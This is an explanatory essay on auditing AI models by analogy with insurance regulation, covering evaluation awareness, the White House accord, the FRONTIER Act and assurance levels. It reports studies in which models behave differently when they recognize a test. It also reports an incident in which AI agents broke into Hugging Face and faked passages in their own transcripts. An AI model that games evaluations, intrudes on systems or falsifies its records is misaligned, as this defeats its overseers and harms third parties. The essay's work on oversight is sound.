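A language model may behave differently in an audit even if nobody at the company intends it to, because test cases often look different from real ones. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured whether models can tell the two kinds apart, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing.

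A model's ability to recognize a test matters to an auditor only if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found evidence that awareness of being tested made models less likely to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. That study was about deception, not discrimination, and newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies. Neither result shows how a current pricing or hiring model would behave, but together they are reason enough to treat the test setting as another input to check.

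An auditor can check this with a counterfactual test. The auditor takes real applications from the log, changes the applicant's group, and submits the original and changed versions in both the company's everyday format and the audit format. If the gap in approvals is six points in the everyday format and one point in the audit format, the audit has missed most of the gap.

The cause might be the format, since Karvonen and Marks found that adding ordinary details about a company can make gaps appear. To separate the two explanations, the auditor can keep the everyday format and add one sentence stating that the case is a test. If the gap shrinks, the model is probably responding to the idea of being tested. If it doesn't, the auditor still can't rule this out, because the model may have recognized both versions as tests. To avoid this problem, the auditor should check whether the gap in the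 test matches the gap in decisions the model made about real customers before the audit began.

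## Which insurance practices carry over to frontier AI

An insurance examiner can choose which policies to see, and the insurer has to produce them. An auditor of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) usually sees only what the developer agrees to show. In the United States, a voluntary agreement and a pending bill could change that.

### The White House accord

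On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring, and a committee of independent directors receives reports from all three.

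The accord set no dates, but on December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by December 31, and to set minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they also "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before any testing had been done.

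The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

The accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that two developers could fulfill the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN called for rules for auditors in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and both firms could gain business from stricter rules on who may do the work. Desai and Sullivan's objection still seems right, because the two-page accord apparently lets a firm assess controls it helped design.

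These audits would be little help in checking a claim about inputs anyway, because the accord lists only cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems as risks. It does not list discrimination or manipulative pricing.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a way to describe how far readers can rely on an audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They work at many organizations, including some that assess AI models themselves. Their scale has four AI Assurance Levels:

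- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on information from the company. They recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information and covers the company as a whole, not just one system. It is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** take progressively less on trust. At AAL-4, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

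Even the best audit now available can't rule out that an AI company is deceiving the auditor. Insurance regulators can come closer to ruling out deception on a narrow question, by recomputing premiums and comparing them with the bills customers received.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require outside audits. It has two tiers, and companies in the upper tier would have to meet the requirements of both.

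| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Who checks | An independent auditor | A verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department |
| What they check | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
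| Minimum frequency | Every year | Every six months |

The auditor would have access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work, and the developer couldn't make payment depend on the result. In the annual audit, however, the developer could restrict note-taking and copying and insist that the auditor work on its premises. That would make it hard to compare records over several months.

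The rules for licensed verifiers are stronger. Verifiers would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, and describe any material limits on their access. A developer that refused access would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The verifier would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would weaken its incentive to be careful. But it could lose its license if a model it verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded and it hadn't warned of the problem.

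The bill concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several kinds of incident. Discrimination by a hiring model would not qualify, even if the model rejected every woman.

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of AI models (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The bill was introduced and referred to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January.

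### The Hugging Face investigation

For now, outside investigators work on terms like those OpenAI set after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI limited their investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could not examine earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans to prevent a recurrence.

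Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand, so they couldn't check its claims.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise in the report.

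The researchers also disclosed that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. An insurance examiner has less reason to worry about this, because an insurer can't decline the next examination.

OpenAI was fairly generous within these limits. It extended a planned two-day visit to six days so that the researchers could fill gaps in the data, and it gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. But the agents had been working on ways to falsify those transcripts, and about 7% of those the researchers evaluated contained successfully faked passages. Like an auditor of an insurer's pricing formula, an auditor of AI agents has to worry about dishonest staff, but also has to ask whether the model could alter its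 own records, which a pricing formula can't do.

The break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's law on frontier models. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law has a narrow definition of reportable incidents, centered on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation.

### What insurance reviewers have to compare against

A regulator can judge a car insurance price because claims arrive every year. Suppose the invented insurer has 10,000 drivers in area B and one in 20 makes a claim each year. It should expect about 500 claims a year, and chance alone will rarely change that number by more than 9%. If the insurer says that drivers in B have 50% more accidents, the regulator can use the claims data to confirm or refute it.

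Nothing similar exists for catastrophic risk. If six companies each ran frontier models for three years without a catastrophe, that record would still be compatible with a yearly risk of about 15% per company, because the chance of 18 company-years without a catastrophe would be (1 − 0.15)¹⁸, or about 5%. This calculation generously assumes that each year is an independent test of the same system. For everyday tasks there is plenty of data but often no agreed outcome. For example, nobody can look up a year later what the right career advice would have been.

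An insurer also has a fixed list of inputs and one legal standard for all of them. Whether a general-purpose assistant should use a piece of information depends on the request. Someone who asks for a Passover menu wants the assistant to consider their religion, but the same person would not want that when applying for a loan. Banning the use of religion in every task would therefore make the assistant worse without making it fairer.

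The FRONTIER Act's general standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could apply that test to the same model and reach very different conclusions, because neither has good data on the risk.

Frontier models also change often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. If a developer updated its model every two weeks, a report issued every six months would have to cover 13 versions.

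These differences affect some insurance practices much more than others.

### Making the company justify its inputs

In insurance, the company has to produce evidence that an input relates to cost. A similar rule for AI would require a company to explain why it gives the model each kind of information and to show that the information improves the model's decisions. For example, a lender whose assistant sees applicants' purchase histories could run the same applications with and without them. If the assistant predicted repayment equally well without the histories, the lender would have no reason to include them.

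Placing the burden of proof on the company makes sense because it has the data and can easily test its system. Doing so also discourages delay. Progressive took about seven months to tell Arizona's examiners that its vendors did supply bankruptcy dates. If Progressive had been unable to use bankruptcies until it produced those dates, it would probably have found them sooner.

For almost any AI product, it is practical to require the developer to justify the inputs its own software adds, such as a customer's profile, memories of earlier conversations, retrieved records and standing instructions. These additions are also where a company could most easily slip in a manipulative input. A developer can't justify every input to a general-purpose model, because it doesn't choose what users type or control everything the model infers.

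### Approving inputs before use

California goes further for car insurance. Insurance Code section 1861.02, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires any optional input to have "a substantial relationship to the risk of loss" and makes using any criterion without approval unfair discrimination in itself.

A rule that limits a company to an approved list of inputs makes an auditor's job easier. The auditor can prove a violation with one real case in which the company used an unlisted input, whereas proving that an input is a proxy takes a lot of data and the result is often arguable. Under such a rule, an AI company would need permission before its hiring tool could consult applicants' social media accounts, for example. If the company had no permission, an auditor could prove a violation by finding one of those accounts in the logs.

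Prior approval of inputs works less well when the input is text. A regulator who approves "the applicant's résumé" has in effect approved everything a capable model can infer from it, including race from the name of a college. The regulator can't approve each inference separately, because nobody can list them all. Prior approval also delays useful changes along with harmful ones, and it requires a standard that the regulator can apply, such as "risk of loss". It therefore suits models that use structured data for a defined purpose, but not general-purpose chatbots.

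### Banning a purpose

Insurance regulators also restrict price optimization, whichever inputs the insurer uses. To enforce a similar ban on an AI company, an auditor would need to know what the company was trying to maximize, including the scores it used in training, the instructions it gave the model and the measure it used to choose between versions.

That last item is easy to overlook. Suppose a retailer tests two versions of a shopping assistant. One recommends a $600 laptop to everyone, and the other recommends a $900 laptop to customers who mention expensive hobbies. If the retailer keeps whichever version earns more per conversation, it may charge customers by their willingness to pay even though nobody wrote an instruction to do so. This concern is more than theoretical, since assistants in the experiments steered apparently wealthy users toward sponsored flights.

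But higher revenue doesn't prove a forbidden purpose, because a better assistant will usually earn more too. An insurance reviewer can compare the selected premium with the indicated one, but laptop recommendations have no such benchmark. The auditor could ask independent experts which laptop suits each customer's stated needs, then check whether the assistant's recommendations differ from the experts' choices more often for wealthy customers. This would be slower and more subjective than comparing two premiums, but it could still expose a strong pattern.

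### Sharing confidential findings

State regulators can read each other's technical reviews through the NAIC's database. Without such sharing, a company can give different accounts to different reviewers, as Allstate did when it told Louisiana that no state had disapproved its method.

The case for sharing findings is even stronger for AI, because thousands of businesses may build on one developer's model. If an auditor discovers that a model favors some applicants whenever the employer limits the number of interviews, that finding concerns every employer using the model. Sharing would also make it harder for a developer to replace a critical auditor with a more agreeable one who doesn't know about the earlier findings.

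An AI company would have to let its auditor share findings with a trusted body and later auditors, but private contracts often forbid this. The FRONTIER Act would partly solve the problem by sending verifiers' reports to the Commerce Department and any state attorneys general who opt in. Some findings would need tighter protection than an insurer's formula does, because a description of how to evade a developer's monitoring could help an attacker.

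Confidentiality can also prevent outsiders from checking a model. The Markup could reconstruct Allstate's pricing rule only because Maryland had put the details in a public database. Regulators would do better to share the sensitive material privately and publish the questions, methods and results.

### Rejecting a model

Some insurance regulators can refuse a pricing plan, as Maryland did with Allstate's, so an insurer that wants approval has to answer their questions.

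The accord gives nobody this power over an AI model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the developer objected, the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing.

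In a state that requires prior approval, an insurer's old prices stay in force while the regulator waits for evidence, whereas under the Act the new model could stay in use until the government had evidence against it.

Rejecting a general-purpose model because it discriminates in lending would also take it away from hospitals, schools and programmers who had no problem with it. If the developer has published the weights, rejecting it wouldn't stop people from running the copies they already have. It would make more sense for a regulator to reject a particular use, such as scoring loan applications with a given version of the model, and leave its other uses alone.

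### Auditing one use at a time

Lending comes closest to insurance. Repayment records can serve as claims data, an application form can supply a fixed list of inputs, and US law already forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex. The bank would be responsible for the system, as an insurer is for its rating plan, and the AI developer would be like a vendor that sells credit scores. The bank would file the exact model version, its instructions, the records it receives and the rule that turns its output into a decision. A new version would need new tests before the bank could switch to it. These tests would have to be quick, because the bank would go without improvements and security fixes until they were finished.

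Repayment records are slightly less informative than insurance claims, because a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid unless it approves some of them at random. If it approved 100 of 10,000 rejected applicants this way and 20 defaulted, it could estimate that 20% of the whole group would default, give or take about eight percentage points. The bank would lose money on some of those loans, but it would have evidence of whether its rejections were justified.

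A company can also restore a fixed list of inputs by limiting what the language model does. The invented insurer could have its email-reading model extract only the applicant's area and driving record, then calculate the premium with the old formula. There would again be only four possible prices, and a mention of a religious holiday could affect the premium only by causing the model to get the area or driving record wrong, and the auditor can check both. The insurer would give up anything else the model might have learned from the email. It would also have to avoid vague fields. If the model rated each applicant's "reliability" from 1 to 10, dialect or religion could influence the rating, and the auditor would again have to search for proxies.

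Hiring is harder to audit than insurance because an employer's record of who performed well comes largely from managers' ratings, which may be biased, and covers only the people it hired. An auditor can still compare acceptance rates and test pairs of résumés, but the evidence that an input predicts good work is much weaker than the evidence that one predicts accidents. Goyal and colleagues list New York City, California and the EU among the places with recent laws that require audits or related assessments of AI.

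State rules on particular uses of AI may also face fewer legal obstacles. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers over catastrophic risk. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would preserve laws on how businesses deploy and use AI. Those laws would probably include a state's rules for lenders and employers.

### Is insurance review good enough to copy?

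Insurance regulation is arguably a poor model for frontier AI. California took until 2006 to stop insurers from averaging away the effect of area, Colorado's testing rule is still unfinished, and New Mexico approved an Allstate filing without reviewing it. A system this slow would fall far behind a technology that changes every few weeks, and a weak review can be worse than none if customers take approval as proof of fairness.

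Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed. Private auditors can probably move faster, but the company they audit usually chooses and pays them. To limit that influence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also propose a separate body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

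In the insurance failures, regulators relied on an insurer's description of its own plan. They did much better when they obtained individual cases, as Maryland and Arizona did. Germer (2026) made a related criticism of the FRONTIER Act in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

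AI companies could copy this part of insurance regulation without waiting for a slow approval process. The six that signed the accord have to hire auditors by December 31. They could give those auditors a contractual right to pick real decisions from the logs without notice, keep copies, and publish any disagreement about what the company redacted.
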